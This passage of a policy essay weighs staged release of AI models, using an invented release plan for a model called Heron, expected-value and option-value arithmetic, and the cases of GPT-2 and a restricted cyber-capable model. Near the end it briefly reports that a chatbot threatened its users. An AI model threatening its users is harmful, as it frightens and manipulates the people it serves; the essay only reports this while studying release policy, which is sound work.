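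That figure depends heavily on the team's inputs. The success rates for each side came from a language model, GPT-5.1, playing five kinds of security expert. The best head start was about 12 weeks when the game included one software flaw and 24 weeks when it included two, but real software has thousands. A game like this can't confirm that attacks fell, but it is useful for finding out which facts matter most. In this one, the speed at which defenders write and test repairs mattered more than most of the attackers' abilities.

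### A plan for an imaginary model

Much of the argument about past releases arose because nobody had written down what would count as success. A developer could define success before the release. Suppose a company has built a model, Heron, that is unusually good at finding flaws in websites. The company's plan might look like this, with all figures invented.

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
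|---|---|
| Feared harm | Thieves use Heron to break into online shops and steal customers' card details |
| Baseline | Thieves already have the best public models, and 5% of shops suffer such a theft in a normal half-year |
| Prediction | In the half-year after full release, 10% of unprepared shops and 5% of prepared ones suffer a theft |
| Access | Of 1,000 qualified shops, 500 drawn by lot get Heron on 1 January, and the others get it with the public |
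| Indicators | Dates on which shops install repairs, rival models' monthly scores on an agreed test, and thefts from both groups |
| End date | Full release on 1 July |
| Grounds for extending | On 1 June, fewer than half of the early shops have repaired their serious flaws and no public model matches Heron. The company may then wait 60 more days, once |
| Grounds for stopping early | The weights leak or a public model matches Heron. All the shops then get access at once |
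| Success | In the half-year after full release, the early shops suffer at least 20 fewer thefts than the others |
| Failure | The early shops suffer as many thefts as the others, or more |

There is no agreed length for a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests 90 days as a possible standard for large software developers, in line with the usual deadline for fixing a flaw. Heron's company allows six months because small shops have few programmers.

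If the prediction is right, the shops that waited will suffer about 50 thefts and the early shops about 25. Chance alone could easily change that difference by ten or so, which is why the plan requires the company to report a difference of 1 to 19 thefts as inconclusive. The company has about a 75% chance of reporting success if the head start really halves the risk, and about a 2% chance if it does nothing.

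The plan also tests whether Heron was dangerous. If the shops that waited have only about 25 thefts, as in a normal half-year, the feared increase did not happen and the company was probably too cautious. The company can't credit its precautions for the low number, because those shops didn't have them.

I chose online shops that write their own websites because a repair to one doesn't protect another. Thieves could still move from prepared shops to unprepared ones. If there are 100,000 online shops in the country, 25 displaced thefts would hardly affect the 500 shops that waited, so the comparison would remain fair. But the total number of thefts might not have fallen. The trial can show that a head start protects the shops that get one, but the company would still need imperfect national crime figures to judge whether everyone else was better off.

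A developer can write such a plan before anyone knows how the model will perform. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, settings and analysis on 25 March 2026, then applied them to six models released later. Registration leaves a dated copy, so a company can't quietly change the threshold after seeing the results.

### Who should check the plan?

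The company that sells a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether its release went well. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The researchers worried that developers would otherwise favour their friends or use access to shape public opinion of their products. They also thought outside testers might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A board could protect these testers and make sure they came from a wide range of fields.

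The Stanford proposal was mainly about choosing testers, but the same board could also oversee a plan like Heron's. It could draw the lots, keep the registered copy, decide whether the grounds for an extension apply and publish the result. The laboratory trial is a modest precedent. An independent statistician assigned its participants using a public source of random numbers, and an industry body helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

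A board inside the company would be easier to set up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could specify when a staged release is adequate and oversee particular releases, but that its influence depends on its expertise and resources and on whether its decisions are binding. A company that can overrule its board will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to launch. Government officials could require a company to comply and demand records, but they may have other aims, as with the American directive that barred foreign users in June 2026.

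Any board would need far more information than developers now publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that seven developers disclosed the stages of a release, but no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Without those statistics, a board can't tell whether ten cases of misuse came from a thousand users or a hundred million. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders can't analyse incident reports that developers keep private. European Union law requires developers of the models with the most serious risks to report serious incidents. That helps, but a regulator that receives only those reports can't work out how common less serious incidents are.

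For Heron, the company would have to give the board a list of applicants, the date each got access, and the number of people using the model each month. It would also have to provide the requests its safeguards blocked, the accounts it closed for misuse, and the results of every test on rival models, including those that suggested its own model was nothing unusual. The shops would have to report their repairs and thefts. Much of this information would help an attacker, so the board should see all of it but publish only totals, and release the details of each flaw only after the shop has repaired it.

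## How can the practice be justified while its effect is unknown?

A developer has to choose how to release a model before anyone can know how much harm each choice would cause, so staging can be the right choice even if it turns out to have prevented nothing. Supporters argue that staging does more good than harm on average, lets developers decide later whether to release more, is a sensible precaution, and gives developers practice for more dangerous models. These arguments are fairly strong for a short delay in which people learn or repair something, but much weaker for a restriction with no end date.

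### Good decisions and good outcomes

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result came from luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor chose to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. The doctor knew the same facts in both versions, and the researchers had reminded the students to rate the quality of the thinking.

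This tendency is called outcome bias. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

The same bias affects arguments about GPT-2. Someone who calls OpenAI foolish because nobody seriously misused the model is judging the decision by its result. A fair judgment would depend on what OpenAI knew, or could have found out, in February 2019.

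Baron and Hershey describe two ways that outcomes can still be relevant to judging a decision. First, the person who decided may have known things that the person judging doesn't. Developers test their models in private, so if attackers do great damage with a model that a company called safe, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the tests were careless. Second, people who face a series of similar decisions can learn the odds from earlier results.

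People are not very good at crediting others for this kind of learning. In another of the experiments, a student drew a card from one of two decks and won $20 if it was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a loss, because the loss suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but it doesn't make sense after a win. Yet people became more willing to let the student choose for them when the student won both draws, and less willing when the student lost both. A developer that changes its release policy because of what it learned may likewise get little credit if the next release goes badly.

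### Is the delay worth its cost?

The expected value of a decision is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. On this measure, staging is worthwhile if

*p* × *a* × *s* × *H* > cost.

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, and *H* is the harm people would do with a dangerous model after an immediate full release. *a* is the share of that harm that staging averts while the head start lasts, and *s* is the share of the delay during which attackers have no replica. The cost is everything society loses through the delay, including research and useful products, plus any harm that staging causes.

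If *p* is 5%, *a* is 30%, *s* is 50% and *H* is $1 billion, staging is worth up to $7.5 million. If a replica appears almost immediately, so that *s* is only 5%, the limit falls to $750,000.

Shevlane estimates that attackers had to wait four to seven of the nine months for something similar to GPT-2, which puts *s* at roughly 45% to 80%. The formula slightly understates the benefit because it assumes that all of it ends when a replica appears. But a repair that someone installs before then continues to protect them.

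The other figures are much harder to estimate. A reasonable person might put *p* anywhere from 1% to 10%, *a* from 10% to 50%, *s* from 5% to 90% and *H* from $100 million to $5 billion. Multiplying the lowest figures gives $5,000, and multiplying the highest gives $225 million. A developer can easily choose figures within these ranges to justify either staging a release or releasing the model all at once.

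Working backwards from the cost is often easier. If the delay costs $5 million and the other figures are as in the first example, staging is worth the cost when the chance of danger is above about 3.3%. If *s* is 5% instead, the chance has to be above 33%. People who can't agree on whether the chance is 4% or 8% may still agree that it is below 33%, and therefore that staging isn't worth the cost in the second case.

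The argument fails if the drawbacks of staged release outweigh its benefit, and in some cases even the smallest drawback would. If defenders do nothing with the time, *a* is zero. It could be negative if defenders without access need the model more than attackers do, or if the announcement attracts attackers who would otherwise have ignored the model.

### Keeping the choice open

OpenAI could reverse its February 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 by publishing the model later, but it could not have taken the model back after publishing it.

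Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) to explain when people should wait before developing natural land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Turning the forest into farmland can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still choose to clear or preserve it after finding out what it contains.

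We can apply the same reasoning to a language model, using invented figures. Suppose publishing the weights brings society $30 million if the model is harmless and costs it $200 million if the model is dangerous. Suppose also that the chance of danger is 10% and that waiting six months to publish costs $5 million.

| Plan | Result if harmless | Average result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
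| Publish now | +$30 million | −$200 million | +$7 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, find out, and publish only if harmless | +$25 million | 0 | +$22.5 million |
| Wait, and detect the danger half the time | +$25 million | −$102.5 million | +$12.3 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, and publish | +$25 million | −$205 million | +$2 million |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting to find out whether the model is dangerous is better than either. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing unless people learn by waiting. But they don't have to learn everything. With these figures, waiting is still the best choice as long as the developer would detect at least about a quarter of dangerous models and never mistake a harmless one for a dangerous one.

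A developer that would publish the model whatever it found is in the position described in the last row of the table. To avoid that, it needs some idea of which findings would change its mind. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with public weights, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release advanced models openly.

Waiting also can't reveal dangers that depend on later inventions. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that people may unlock worrying abilities in a published model with new techniques and tools. A six-month trial would miss an ability that nobody learns to use until two years later.

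This argument is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw them. If the developer in the example offers the model to everyone immediately, and people would do $20 million of harm before a dangerous model was withdrawn, the expected value is $25 million, which is better than waiting. Waiting is better only if the harm before withdrawal would exceed $45 million. That could happen with a model for attacking computers, since a thief can empty an account within hours.

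Hosting a model on a server makes its release easier to reverse, but not completely reversible, partly because other developers can copy the model's abilities. The business newsletter Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how developers, mostly in China, do this to leading models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Withdrawing the original model does not remove the copies.

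### When can precaution guide a decision?

Some possible harms are so large that even a tiny chance of them dominates the calculation. If *H* is $1 trillion and *a* and *s* keep their earlier values, staging is worth up to $15 million when *p* is 1 in 10,000 and up to $150,000 when *p* is 1 in a million. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a new technology. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from AI with human-level general abilities, because there is no past data to calibrate predictions.

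People who share that doubt may still want to be careful, and they often appeal to the precautionary principle. The strongest form of the principle forbids an action until someone proves that the action is safe. This can't guide a release decision, because delay has risks too. If a hospital has to wait for a tool that finds flaws in its software, it may suffer a break-in that the tool would have prevented. Nobody can prove that either releasing or withholding the model is safe, so the principle forbids both.

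The OECD describes the same difficulty with global warming. Money spent on controlling it may be unrecoverable, but the damage that builds up while people wait for better science may also be irreversible.

A usable version has to be narrower. A developer could restrict a model without proof of harm if:

- it can describe how people would do grave and lasting damage with the model, and has tested the crucial step
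- the restriction would make this harder for them
- the restriction doesn't expose others to a comparable danger
- the restriction ends on a set date unless new evidence justifies extending it.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 only partly met the first condition. Clark wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had forecast the right kinds of misuse but had not done enough experiments to justify each forecast. For instance, no experiment supported its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online. He thought the survey comparing machine-written and real news articles was more helpful. The third condition was easy to meet, since few people needed GPT-2 to protect themselves, but OpenAI did not set a date.

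Anthropic had better evidence for Mythos Preview, which had already written working attacks in tests. But the third condition is much harder to meet for this model, because the organisations outside Glasswing also had software to defend. Anthropic has also not said when it will lift the restriction on the model's abilities. Precaution is therefore a better argument for its decision in April 2026 than for keeping the same restriction indefinitely.

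### Was GPT-2 useful practice?

The fourth ground is that a cautious release can set a useful example even if the model is fairly harmless. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at the chip maker Nvidia, took this view in 2019. The Decoder quotes her as saying that staging was not particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might be useful because "it sets a precedent for future projects".

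It is hard to say whether staged release caught on. The Decoder writes that it did not, and that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. But Casper and colleagues noted in early 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly committed to staged deployments. Both can be true, because developers had largely switched from releasing successively larger versions of a model to widening access to it in stages.

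Clark handled communications about GPT-2 at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic, and was a senior figure there when it restricted Mythos Preview. He and his colleagues had at least thought about such a decision before.

However, release habits don't look like a settled norm. The analyst firm RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) follows OpenAI from GPT-2, which it eventually opened, to the closed GPT-3 and then to gpt-oss, whose weights it published in 2025. Meta moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way. If GPT-2 had set a strong precedent, we would expect OpenAI to be more consistent.

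Nobody can observe what developers would have done in 2026 if OpenAI had published GPT-2 immediately in 2019, so this justification also lacks a comparison. Anthropic would probably still have held back a model that could attack every major operating system. People who find software flaws had been warning vendors privately for decades, and Project Glasswing is closer to that practice than to the release of GPT-2.

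The example may also have had the opposite of the effect OpenAI wanted. Clark suspects the slow release led to more replicas, because people saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to prove it wrong. Leahy's attempt partly fits this, but the cloud companies had their own reasons to support copying, so an immediate release might not have reduced copying much.

Clark also estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. This is a strong argument against permanent restriction but a weaker one against staging. A 200-fold fall in five years means that the cost halves about every eight months, so after a nine-month delay a copy would still cost a little under half of what it did at the start.

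The precedent argument also depends on the others. Suppose OpenAI's example made developers 10 percentage points more likely to stage each of ten later releases, and staging each one was worth $7.5 million. The example would then be worth $7.5 million too. But if staging doesn't reduce harm, persuading other developers to do it has no value unless they learn something else from it, such as how to build better safeguards.

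### What does staging cost, and who pays?

A delay mostly hurts people who don't get early access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that open models make it easier for scientists to work together and reproduce results, and that people in poorer countries can adapt them cheaply to local needs. A developer can give some researchers early access, but it is likely to choose people it already knows.

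If the delay is short, most of the harm to people without access is temporary. Open models are usually only months behind the best closed ones, so a scientist without access loses some months of work. A defender's loss may be permanent, though, if attackers break in during those months.

The Stimson Center also fears that governments and companies will restrict models instead of improving security. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the main American cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget by $700 million. It gives no evidence that restricting Mythos caused the proposal, and Anthropic's restricted release included money for repairs. But the concern is reasonable, because keeping a list of approved users is much easier than repairing old software in thousands of hospitals.

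Restricted access also gives a few people great power. Once a developer can decide who gets a model, a government may want to decide too, as happened in June 2026. Clark had warned two years earlier that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give back a power. The Stimson Center adds that foreign countries may turn to Chinese AI if they see that the United States can cut off their access at will.

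A developer can reduce this danger by publishing its criteria, letting an outside body apply them and setting an end date. These steps would not stop a determined government. Still, the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so it mostly objects to making such restrictions routine.

Outsiders also have reason to ask whether safety is the real motive. Stratechery expresses sympathy for people who call Anthropic's warnings scare-mongering for marketing, though it accepts that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified. It complains more broadly that Anthropic's safety policies keep benefiting the company's business. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to secretly make the model less useful for building advanced language models, a restriction that would have affected its competitors. It estimated that this would involve about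 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to tell users whenever the restriction applied and to pass their requests to an older model.

According to Stratechery, Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and this is more worrying than cynicism would be. Outsiders can't know whether a company is sincere, but they can check whether it accepts restrictions that cost it money, such as an end date it can't extend by itself, or an independent body that can tell it to release a model to its competitors' customers sooner than it would like.

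If a developer's warnings repeatedly appear wrong, few people may also listen to the next one. A developer that stages every model with a 5% chance of being dangerous will issue warnings that look like false alarms 95% of the time, even if the policy is good. After 20 such releases, there is a 36% chance that none of the models was dangerous.

The developer can limit the damage to its credibility by stating the risk precisely. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release looks foolish if nothing happens. If it instead says that there is a 5% chance of serious harm and that it will wait three months for that reason, its estimate can be tested over 20 releases. Over a series like that, outcomes are a fair guide to the quality of decisions.

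### Is staging superfluous if other precautions work?

The forum post *Staged release* argues that good precautions make staging nearly superfluous. To illustrate, suppose a company's tests miss half of all dangerous models and its safeguards fail on half of those. A quarter of dangerous models then get through, and a staged release that catches half of these prevents harm from one in eight. If the tests and the safeguards each fail only a tenth of the time, 1% get through and the same staged release prevents harm from one in 200, which makes it 25 times less useful.

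The calculation assumes that the precautions fail independently, which is often too optimistic. The same staff may design the tests and the safeguards, so an attack they didn't think of would get past both. One reply to the forum post says that staging makes sense briefly, while the developer confirms that there are no safety problems, because broader testing may find flaws that the company's own testers missed.

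For example, within three days of Fable 5's release, Amazon told the White House about a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that people had used the method to find only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. So the safeguards had a gap that Anthropic's tests had not closed, though it may not have mattered much. Releasing the model first to a limited group that included Amazon might have revealed the gap within a few weeks, before the public had access.

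The argument that staging is unnecessary mostly fails for published weights, because the only other precaution is testing before publication. For a hosted model, the argument is good if the company's other precautions are good, and outsiders need some way to check that.

### How much evidence should come first?

People who accept all this may still disagree about the burden of proof. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers make major commitments. Casper and colleagues replied that if the standard is too high, policymakers will neglect dangers that are hard to study. They also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

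Casper and colleagues are right that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been about 39%.

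However, a harmless model would also have no record of harm, so a developer that treats that as a reason for restriction will never have a reason to lift the restriction.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with fairly little burden.

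Casper and colleagues mention staged release among the more burdensome process measures, but for a company that can't get the model, it works like a ban. The evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on how much the restriction burdens other people. A plausible worry may be enough for a two-week trial with a few hundred users. To keep a tool from most of the world's hospitals for a year, a developer should have experiments that show what attackers could do with it and evidence that they can't get the same ability elsewhere.

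The two camps agree on more than this dispute suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the group's 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a reason to examine the group's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

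A lack of evidence also becomes less of an excuse once a developer has had the chance to collect some. In 2019 OpenAI could fairly say that nobody had tried a staged release of a language model and that it had to start somewhere. A company that restricts a model today could keep records like those in the plan for Heron. If it doesn't, it will have a weaker case for restricting its next model on the grounds that nobody knows what would happen without the restriction.
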